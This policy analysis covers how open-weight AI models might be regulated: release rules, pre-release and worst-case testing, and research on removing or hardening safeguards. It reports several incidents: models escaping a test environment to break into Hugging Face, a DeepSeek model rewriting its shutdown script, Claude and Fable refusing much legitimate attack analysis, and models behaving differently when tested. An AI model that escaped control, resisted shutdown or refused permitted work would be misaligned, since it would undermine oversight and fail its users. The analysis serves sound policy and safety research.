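The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 show how well this remedy can work for closed models. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to cut off every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did so late that day, and that it restored Fable worldwide after announcing on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls.

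Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It supported a power to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set out a fair process. If the government was right, the shutdown contained the danger, and if it was wrong, customers lost less than three weeks of access. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order would have reached only the company's own service.

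OpenAI's blueprint would do even less about the water-utility model. CAISI would have evaluated it before March 1 and presumably missed the flaw too, and after release the only remedy left would be liability. Graded release would have a better chance of preventing the problem. If the company had given the weights only to vetted researchers for several months, one of them might have discovered the prompting method while there were still few copies. But the flaw could just as easily have taken a year to surface.

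### Replies to the recall problem

Supporters of a common rule can answer that developers might make open models safer before publishing them. In the July reply Anthropic published, Amodei cited the company's research with the firm AE Studio on modular training strategies and wrote that there may be promising methods. If such a method worked, a model could pass the test with its weights public, and nobody would need to recall it. Özcan and colleagues describe other techniques for making safeguards hard to remove, but consider all of them early-stage.

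Another answer is to prepare for dangerous models that get out anyway. The second part of Anthropic's framework covers defences that work wherever a threat comes from. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences. Governments would watch for new pathogens and stockpile respirators for essential workers. For cyberattacks, Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, with a turnaround of under seven days. It also proposes sending engineers to help water utilities and similar operators, and keeping a reserve of replacement control hardware. In the water-utility example, those measures would protect people better than any of the three remedies. But Anthropic acknowledges that the most important defences take years to build, and a model can spread around the world in a day.

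Neither answer solves the problem with the third remedy. Lawmakers could still apply one test to every capable model, but they would have to give the agency a way to stop an open release before it happens.

### Small laboratories below the threshold

A laboratory can train a powerful model without being covered by Anthropic's rule. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $21 million. Salaries and failed experiments add a great deal to that, but a laboratory could plausibly train the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the example for well under $1 billion a year. If it also earned less than $500 million, it would have no obligations to the agency and could publish the weights untested.

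Kahn reported Amodei's argument that such exemptions help smaller rivals. This is a fair reply to people who accuse Anthropic of protecting itself from competition, but it doesn't address the danger, because a model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

Amodei's own statements also differ on which developers the rule should cover. In the June essay, he proposed testing every model above a compute threshold, regardless of the developer's income. The framework released with it adds the financial conditions. In July he asked for tests of all sufficiently capable models. In an August post on X, he supported a reported plan for the Trump administration to test open-weight models as they got closer to the frontier. The small laboratory would fall outside the framework, but the other three versions could cover it.

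Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less compute. Such a threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. A workable version would probably require a short screening test for any model above a fairly low compute threshold, then a full evaluation for those that did well on it. Amodei's post describes a similar process, with stricter tests for frontier models than for others.

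Khan warns that evaluations and audits could act as a "tollbooth" for startups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Testing takes fairly little computing power compared with training. Expert staff are the larger expense, and a small laboratory might pay little if the government employed them.

The largest companies may well reach dangerous capabilities first, which would give the agency time to lower its threshold before smaller laboratories catch up, but that time could be short. Amodei himself thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and a small American laboratory might use the same technique. An agency that reviewed its criteria only once a year could easily act too late.

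## The case for free release and rules aimed at specific harms

Supporters of free release want developers to be free to publish weights without government permission, and want the law to focus on the harm people do with AI. Some would add no rules about release. Others would offer companies legal protection in exchange for testing and publishing models, or would spend public money on safer open models. They all expect open weights to bring benefits, and think a ban or a slow approval process would put those benefits at risk.

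### The benefits supporters expect

Most organisations cannot afford to train a capable model. In the July 24 letter that Microsoft published, the signers wrote that startups, universities and public bodies could build on open weights "without training one from scratch or paying frontier-model prices for every task". The delivery company DoorDash plans to do roughly this. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash will keep its most sensitive work with a US provider and send routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

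Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments will never build a frontier model and will instead adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. If US companies stop publishing weights, those governments will probably use Chinese models, which already account for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face. Many downloads never lead to a working product, so that figure makes the shift to Chinese models look more settled than it is.

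Open weights also increase competition. Any company with enough servers can host an open model, while only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that hosts selling the same model undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of computing. Developers of closed models then have to justify charging more.

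Customers who run their own copy of a model have more control over it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that they can keep their data on their own machines, stay with one version for as long as they like and disconnect the model from the internet. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes using open weights in legal practice for privileged documents and for work that a court or regulator may want to check later. Some machines, such as rescue drones, need a local copy because they can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre.

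The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 strengthened this argument, because a company running downloaded weights would have kept working. The government's power to take a closed model offline is useful if the model is dangerous, but it is also a risk to every business that relies on the model. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that foreign customers "will plan around that uncertainty", partly by turning to Chinese systems.

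The signers of the July 24 letter also think openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If most of the economy depends on two or three of them, one breach or outage could affect nearly everyone.

Supporters of free release often cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The staff then made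 progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

The incident is good evidence that a closed model can escape its developer's control and that defenders can't always depend on a vendor's safeguards. It is weaker evidence for letting everyone download a model, because a vetted security team could have used a closed model with fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya, which also discusses the incident, recommends graded access with accountability.

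### The startups' letter against a ban

On July 22, two days before the larger letter, nearly 200 US startups sent their own letters to Trump and senior commerce and science policy officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The signers included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*).

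The startups' immediate concern was cost. Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the rest paying Anthropic. But a ban may have been less likely than the startups feared. *白宫被警告* (2026), 观察者网's Chinese account of Politico's reporting, cites two unnamed people who said senior officials had discussed the issue without seriously considering a complete ban.

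The startups cited a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half of the companies ran most of their live workloads on open-weight models. Most of these companies used American hosts or their own hardware. The survey shows how much they depend on open weights, but not how many of the models were Chinese or how hard they would be to replace.

The letter is more detailed than its opposition to a ban suggests. 新浪网's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, has a full translation with five principles:

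- Developers should stay free to publish weights unless the government can show that release is materially riskier than offering similar access through a host, and that no narrower safeguard would deal with the risk. Any lasting threshold should rest on clear legislation and have public, time-limited standards.
- Americans should keep access to existing open models. Hosts of frontier-scale models could check customers' identities, keep logs and limit how fast people use the service.
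- Agencies could set stricter security rules for models under a foreign adversary's control when government or critical infrastructure uses them. An ordinary business running Chinese weights on American machines should not trigger those rules by itself.
- The government should concentrate on what it can observe and enforce, such as remote access to controlled chips, model theft and large-scale unauthorised copying of a model's abilities.
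- Every control should have a stated aim, a way to measure its results and a date for review. Agencies should also compare those results with what is available abroad.

This demand for narrow rules puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the graded release that Özcan and colleagues propose puts it on the developer. The startups compare release only with hosted access, leaving out other ways of measuring the risk a release adds.

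Customer checks by hosts are practical for a model like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home. They would be much less effective for a smaller model, or against a criminal group with its own servers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also opposes a ban on Chinese models but would require any model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the US market.

### Existing law, with no rule on release

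The simplest position is that governments should add no release rule and apply existing law to harmful uses. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits a crime whether they used an open model, a closed model or no model. Prosecutors can charge that person without proving how the developer released its weights. This position fits the July 24 signers' emphasis on demonstrated harms and IBM's 2023 proposal for rules on particular uses.

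One advantage of rules aimed at specific harms is that officials don't have to predict which models will turn out to be dangerous. Developers don't have to wait for a decision before release, and a hospital using one of those models to summarise records faces no new restrictions. The Trump administration's voluntary review framework is similar in one respect, because it disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

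The disadvantage is that the law responds only after someone has attempted or done harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that campaigners should press for early action only if waiting for the first warning event would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. With criminals who use open models for hacking, governments can wait, because there will probably be smaller attacks first that they can respond to.

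That is a strong argument against using ordinary cybercrime to justify licensing every open model. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could start a pandemic. Even with hacking, if a government waits for the first attack, it is too late to keep that model's weights private. The government can then only strengthen defences, pursue the attackers and restrict later models.

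### The Manhattan Institute's antitrust safe harbour

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed an antitrust safe harbour to get the leading US laboratories to release more open models. A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. Antitrust law stops competitors from colluding.

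The laboratories want this protection because they could face lawsuits for working together, for example by sharing information about customers who distil their models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. The Manhattan Institute would make companies give the public something in return. Its conditions are as follows:

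- **Claiming the protection.** The commitments apply to laboratories that claim the antitrust safe harbour.
- **Purpose.** They can use it to cooperate on safety and to resist theft and distillation at the frontier.
- **Publication.** They commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models.
- **Timing.** They publish these versions on a predictable schedule.
- **Evaluation.** Each model must pass an independent risk evaluation before its weights come out.

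The schedule is there because American companies publish weights irregularly, so a business can't plan around the next release. Many developers choose the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The Manhattan Institute points to independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and to hijack. More American releases would give those businesses another choice.

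This proposal resembles compulsory testing. A participating laboratory cannot publish a model that fails its evaluation, so the evaluator effectively decides which weights are released. The main difference from Anthropic's plan is that companies choose whether to take part. A startup that already publishes its weights and does not want to cooperate with its rivals would gain little by joining.

An antitrust safe harbour also leaves a developer exposed to other lawsuits, such as those from victims of an attack that used the published weights. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer-rights group, suggested rethinking product liability to encourage safe development, with testing and certification for open models. Lawmakers could, for instance, give a developer a defence in court if it had run agreed tests and published the results. It is hard to say how much that defence would help because, as Mishcon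 de Reya notes, no court has yet decided whether it is negligent to release a frontier open model that enables a major attack.

The politics are also difficult. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers the administration's hostile response to the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development. A moat here is a barrier that keeps competitors out. The Manhattan Institute's version is narrower and requires the companies to help potential competitors, which might make it easier to accept.

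### Public support for safer American models

The government could also pay for the open models it wants people to use. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria, promise a sum of money, and pay a laboratory only when it delivered a model that met the criteria. It would take no ownership stake. Hedlin thinks the fund needs tens of billions of dollars, partly because some open-weight laboratories struggle to attract investors when they give away their main product.

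Hedlin would also have federal agencies favour secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Another idea is for closed laboratories to sell distillation rights, so that an American open-weight developer could pay to train on the outputs of a leading closed model. The closed laboratory would then earn some income from a practice it now tries to stop.

Hedlin's reasons are partly about safety. The US has the researchers and computing power to work on removing dangerous abilities from open models and making safeguards harder to strip out, and new American releases could spread those methods around the world. Hedlin also thinks China would be more willing to agree on common standards if both countries had frontier open models for the standards to cover. Otherwise, an American proposal could look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

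Brookings shares the goal of a strong American open-weight industry but relies more on private business. It expects companies to earn money by adapting models, hosting them and building agents, and points to Linux and Android as open systems that supported profitable products. It mainly asks the government to avoid rules that penalise open models. Some supporters combine help for American models with restrictions on Chinese ones. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton proposed banning federal contractors from using Chinese models, partly to create demand for American alternatives.

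Public money would probably help ordinary users most. A hospital choosing between two equally good models has good reason to take the one that is harder to hijack, but an attacker would prefer the least protected model available and could keep using it. The payment criteria would also require a safety test, but a developer that failed it would lose the money and could still publish the weights. Hedlin's plan alone would not stop the release of a dangerous model, so the US could adopt it alongside a release rule.

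### Why the same test may burden open developers more

A rule that treats open and closed models identically can still be much harder for open developers to meet, partly because of cost. A $2 million evaluation would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $20 million. Mishcon de Reya argues that a rich laboratory could absorb the cost of Anthropic's proposal more easily than a small open-source team could. Delay has a similar effect. TBPN's *The Three Anthropic Proposals* warns that small companies with safe models could spend years in a review queue while those with large Washington offices cope better.

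Open developers also have fewer ways to recover the cost of testing. A closed developer can spread it over everyone who uses the model. Once an open developer publishes the weights, other hosts can sell access to the same model for less because they did not pay for the test. The open developer can earn money from its own hosting service or custom work, but it usually earns nothing from other people's copies.

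A bad result is also harder to fix, because someone planning to publish weights can't rely on filters or customer checks. They have to either change the model itself in a way that others can't easily undo or keep it private.

An open project run by volunteers may have contributors in several countries, no legal department, and nobody in a position to sign a risk report for the whole group. The risk of a large fine might make them stop. Volunteers rarely train frontier models from scratch, so a high compute threshold would exempt nearly all of them. The law would affect them mainly if it also held people who modify a large model responsible for their changes.

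Provos (2026) adds in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that a permission system would bind law-abiding American companies while open models spread beyond its reach, and so would weaken the developers most willing to cooperate.

Governments can reduce some of these burdens by exempting small developers, paying evaluators and setting deadlines for decisions. Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, provided AI laboratories don't set the threshold alone. These measures don't give open developers control over other people's copies, so developers would have a legitimate complaint about a law that required user accounts or a shutdown switch as ends in themselves. A test of the risk that remains after safeguards would be easier to defend, even if open models failed it more often.

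### Objections and replies

A piece in Tech Policy Press argues against free release, saying that a safety review is worth little unless the government can ban models that fail it. Supporters of free release have replies to this and other common objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Punishment after harm doesn't deter people who expect to stay anonymous. | Governments can require hosts to check customers. People willing to break the law could also download a foreign model if the US restricted its own. |
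| Letting outsiders inspect weights doesn't by itself produce safeguards. | Researchers need models to experiment on, and methods they develop on open models may improve other models too. |
| A government must be able to ban models that fail a safety review. Many laws are useful despite imperfect enforcement, including gun laws. | A ban would mainly restrict lawful companies and researchers, while copies remained available abroad. |

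The objection about anonymity is strongest when someone runs a model entirely on their own machines, because neither the developer nor a hosting company has a record of its use. Police may still trace a hacker through the victim's network or a ransom payment. But they are less likely to deter someone in a country that won't extradite suspects, and very unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. So existing law cannot be the only protection against the worst harms. Whether a release rule would do better depends on how easily those people could get an equally capable model elsewhere.

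The objection about inspection shows a weakness in the signers' comparison with open-source software. When a volunteer finds a bug in a program, someone can usually correct the faulty lines, and most users will install the update. A model has no such lines to correct when a researcher finds a dangerous ability in it. Even if the developer removes the ability by retraining the model, an attacker can keep the old copy.

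Inspection is more likely to benefit later models. *Position* (2025) proposes making frontier laboratories publish small versions of their models, based on the claim that safety methods discovered on small open models reliably transfer to larger ones. If so, outside researchers can contribute a great deal to safety, much of it without the weights of the most capable models. The need for scrutiny would then be a good reason to publish small models but a weaker reason to publish frontier models.

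## What a pre-release test can show about a model that others will modify

A regulator that approves an open-weight model approves one set of weights, but people may end up running many modified versions. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone to download as easily as the original.

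People also weaken safeguards by accident. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, the model may refuse less often than before, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the change. Even a company with no bad intent may therefore be using a version of an approved model that no regulator has examined.

Testing before release is still worth doing, because testers can modify the model too. How much the result shows depends on how much effort they put into modifying it.

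### Three ways to test the same model

In the simplest test, testers take the model as the developer plans to release it, ask for help with, say, a biological weapon, and record how often it refuses. In a more demanding test, they remove the refusals and then measure what the model knows and can do. In a worst-case test, they also fine-tune the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task and usually give it tools such as a web browser.

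The choice of test can change the result a great deal. In November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters off, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open release. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, refusals are an especially poor guide to the risk from frontier models.

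| Test | What a regulator can conclude from a pass | What can overturn that conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | People who leave the model unchanged are unlikely to get dangerous help | A new jailbreak, or the first modified copy without safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | The refusals were not hiding a dangerous ability | Fine-tuning on specialist data, or better tools connected to the model |
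| Worst case | An attacker with the testers' skill, data and budget probably can't make the model dangerous | An attacker with better data, methods or tools than the testers had |

A pre-release test can give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If testers get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack, the regulator knows that it can be done. If they don't, the model may still be capable of one, because the testers may have used the wrong approach or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the results of simulated tampering a lower bound on what attackers could get from a model, because a different attack might work better. This is more accurate than Tse and colleagues' description of simulated tampering as a way to find an upper bound.

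### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expert skills, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the resources to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then fine-tuned one version for biology and another for hacking.

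Testing only the released model can understate what a modified version can do in biology. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

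OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that threshold, so the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that experts rarely write down) and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

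Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking-competition puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from problems such as poor use of time or dropping promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

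Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. That is good evidence about what a capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, and better evidence than a refusal rate. OpenAI had more expertise in training its own model than almost any attacker would.

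The study still has gaps. The training sets were fairly small and the tools basic, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and nobody knows exactly how well their scores predict success in a laboratory. Zhang notes that the best open and closed models were already within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the tacit-knowledge test, which leaves little room to detect further progress. SecureBio helped, but OpenAI did most of the evaluation itself and wanted to release the model.

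The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The extra danger from gpt-oss may therefore have been even smaller than the comparison suggests, which strengthens the case for release.

### The government test of Kimi K3

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models don't mention tests of tampering. Apart from OpenAI's, they knew of no frontier open-weight model whose developer had published results from harmful fine-tuning before release.

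In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched it on its own services. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for posting the weights.

K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, but well behind the best closed models. The agencies gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

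In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

The agencies disabled the safeguards on the US closed models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so its results are close to what they would be without safeguards. But the agencies reported no results for a fine-tuned K3, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their overall rating of K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

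A regulator could have concluded that K3 was much less capable than the best closed models at these tasks, but not that every modified copy would remain so. The modest gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss are some reassurance, but K3 is far more capable, and better hacking data or tools might improve it more. According to the agencies, K3 could already attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

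### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

A test of the released model would be much more informative if safeguards survived fine-tuning. Some researchers have therefore tried tamper-resistant training, in which a developer simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published an early method, TAR, in 2024. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues criticised such safeguards in a study later that year, and another team tested TAR in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the results, TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

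Other methods have had similar problems. Their inventors often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (each step is one update to the weights). But Casper and colleagues found that the best safeguards survived only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Some "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget a subject, have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to Tse and colleagues.

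People who design a defence know which attacks they had in mind, so they can easily build one that passes their own test. Different teams also measure different things. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make results comparable by running the same nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models.

A regulator also has to check a test's assumptions about the attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a defence for models in which the developer protects a small safety-critical part, for instance by encrypting it. The threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part, on the grounds that doing so takes much more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This exclusion may be reasonable for a partly protected release, but it doesn't show that ordinary open weights would resist the same attacker.

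Even a safeguard that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps may be cheap to defeat. Casper and colleagues estimate that that much fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Regulators would learn more if developers reported how much money, time, skill and specialist data an attack needed.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Another way to make a model safer is to prevent it from learning dangerous material. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal and expose the knowledge behind it, but if the model never learned the material, someone who wants it to have that knowledge has to train the model on it.

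O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For the others, a filter removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

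On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models substantially resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the filtered models' resistance, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

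The result is impressive, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and ran for 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which costs about $136 at $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle most with getting good data. The dataset in their study and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined could still afford a good deal of such data.

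Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant biology paper well when they were shown its summary. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model, so this weakness matters most when the material takes an expert to interpret.

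OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model performed about as well on biology as a comparable closed model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text. A regulator should therefore ask what a developer filtered out, how much of it remained and whether the model actually lacks that knowledge.

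Some abilities are also hard to filter out. Casper and colleagues doubt that a developer can easily separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because both require much the same knowledge. For models that generate genetic code, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes removing viral sequences from the training data as the standard precaution. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that fine-tuning and probing a model's internal states can get around such safeguards.

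### Models with removable parts

Filtering is a problem for developers who want legitimate virologists to have a model that knows virology. They could train one model with the virology material and another without it, but two frontier training runs would be extremely expensive. One alternative is GRAM, the modular training method that Amodei cited in the reply Anthropic published in July.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers changes mainly the virology module and often leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology. With four modules, a developer can produce sixteen versions of a model from a single training run.

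A developer could use this to publish the weights without the virology module while offering the full model to vetted laboratories through its own service. Users of the published weights could not switch the module back on and would have to train the model on virology again.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the lost ability was very hard to restore by fine-tuning. By contrast, fine-tuning almost completely restored the ability in a model treated with an unlearning method.

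In a further set of models, ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing the virology module left the larger models further behind unrestricted models of the same size. But the larger models still had more virology knowledge in absolute terms than the smaller ones. This is a serious limitation for open release, because a frontier model could lose most of its virology knowledge and still have enough left to be dangerous.

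Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could guide someone through a task. They haven't yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its commercial models and isn't sure it ever will. For now, a regulator could expect better results from a worst-case test if a model had modular training, but would still need to run the test.

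### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Closed models share part of this problem when developers let customers fine-tune them, because the original safety test doesn't cover the resulting version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. It argues that restricting open weights therefore does not address the more fundamental weakness.

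This is a good argument against testing closed models only in the form the developer sells, but a weaker one for treating the two kinds of release as equally risky. The developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's training data, run filters on the modified version and shut it down. These checks aren't foolproof, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

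A consistent rule would require testing what users can do with the access they receive. For a closed model with a fine-tuning service, testers would try to fine-tune dangerous versions despite the developer's checks. For an open-weight model, they would modify the weights directly, without any checks. A closed model that users can't fine-tune would need neither test, but the developer would have to run the first one before adding a fine-tuning service.

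### How long a result stays valid

A worst-case test reflects only the methods available when the testers did their work. People may later be able to do more with the same weights if someone finds a better way to fine-tune the model, connects it to a new tool or publishes a useful dataset. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised.

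Conclusions about the model as released go out of date soonest. Within days, they may apply to only some users because others have switched to a copy without safeguards. A finding that the model lacks dangerous knowledge should last longer, since an attacker has to supply that knowledge. A finding that the model adds little to what existing open models can do can also last, because newer models will probably overtake it before anyone finds a much better way to use it.

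Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, training methods, design, tools or type of release. These triggers work only if the developer knows about the change, and developers usually won't know what outsiders have done to a published model. A regulator could also set a fixed date for retesting, and retest sooner if a new attack method appeared.

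For an open-weight model, a bad result at that point would mainly be useful for warning potential victims and setting a stricter test for the next release. The original release decision therefore has to allow for better tools over the years people will use the model, though nobody can forecast those tools well.

### What a defensible test would contain

Some developers are starting to treat publication of weights as a separate decision. Under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, approval for its hosted service doesn't carry over to an open release. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with both the strongest downloadable model and leading closed models. The evidence from gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and the work on safeguards suggests what a regulator should require for that second decision:

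- Testers examine the exact weights the developer plans to publish. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study on a near-final version, which was reasonable for research but leaves a small gap in an approval process.
- They report results for the model as released, with its safeguards removed and after harmful fine-tuning. Each version gets the tools an attacker would probably use, including web search.
- They state the attacker's assumed skill, data and budget. "No dangerous ability found" means little without these.
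- An independent team has full access to the weights and enough time to try attacks the developer didn't anticipate.
- If the developer relies on filtered data or tamper-resistant training, outsiders test that protection separately, including with dangerous information supplied to the model.
- Testers compare the model with existing open and closed models and fine-tune the main rivals too if they can afford it. They also judge it against a fixed danger line, because a series of small increases could add up to a large one.
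- They fine-tune the model on ordinary business data to see whether honest users would weaken its safeguards by accident.

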